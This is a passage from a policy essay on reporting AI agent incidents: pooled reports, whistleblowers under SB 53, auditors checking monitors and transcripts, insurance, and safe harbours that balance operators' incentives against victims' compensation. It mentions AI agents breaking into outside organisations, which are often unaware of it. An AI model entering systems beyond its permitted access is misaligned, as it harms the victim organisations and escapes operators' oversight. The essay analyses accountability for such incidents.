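### Pooling, whistleblowers and auditors

If several companies combined their near misses into one anonymous report, each would risk less by contributing. Arnold and Llerena favour this option because it lets governments collect information without punishing companies for uncovering problems. Pooled reports suit cases where a faulty setting harmed nobody. They would not replace a direct notice to an affected organisation, which needs to know whose agent was involved.

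Employees can reveal incidents that their company hides. California's SB 53 protects staff who handle the most serious safety risks if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. A break-in at one small company might not qualify as such a danger, but California's general employment law also protects workers who report suspected crimes. Anthropic's draft federal bill would also require developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts.

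Financial rewards for whistleblowers may matter as well as legal protection. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In healthcare, where employees can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, they revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. SB 53 offers no such reward.

Whistleblowers can usually reveal only what somebody has noticed. In the model, they make concealment riskier but give companies little extra reason to look. An independent auditor can address this by reading a sample of transcripts and checking whether monitors were running. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would combine incident reports with reviews by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An auditor also needs access to runs that the company considers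 uninteresting, since Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs that included a break-in.

Compulsory insurance could give insurers a financial reason to check on operators. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports a discussion of insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on compensation for nuclear accidents. An insurer that had to pay for damage caused by an agent could charge more to an operator with poor logs. But it would need reliable incident reports to set its prices, so insurance would not remove the need for a reporting law.

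### What victims could lose

Opponents of safe harbours object that they let companies pay less for their mistakes. An organisation that has spent weeks rebuilding its servers has the same costs whether or not the operator reported on time. If prompt reporting cancelled the victim's right to compensation, the victim would bear those costs to give the operator a reason to be honest. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue but still wanted a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks.

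A narrower safe harbour could reduce government fines but leave victims' claims intact. It should exclude operators that acted deliberately, filed a false report or ignored an earlier warning. NASA's reporting system likewise excludes deliberate violations by pilots. Prosecutors fined Cruise for a misleading account of a crash. Excluding every serious incident, as the EPA does, would be a mistake for AI agents, because early warnings matter most in those cases. A partial reduction in fines would preserve some incentive to report while still punishing the operator.

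If victims can still claim compensation, reporting remains expensive when the damage is large, but evidence from medicine suggests that the cost may be lower than lawyers fear. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about mistakes and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 (Kachalia et al., 2010). The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period. An operator could still try the same approach by using its first notice to offer to pay for repairs.

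The size of any reduction should depend on how likely outsiders are to discover an incident. If that probability fell from 0.3 to 0.05 in the model, not looking would cost only 0.05 × 20 = 1, the same as monitoring alone. Even if reporting cost nothing, the operator would have no financial reason to look. Most of the organisations that agents are known to have entered in 2026 did not notice, so the true probability may well be low. Reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator and better logs at organisations that agents might enter would raise that probability.
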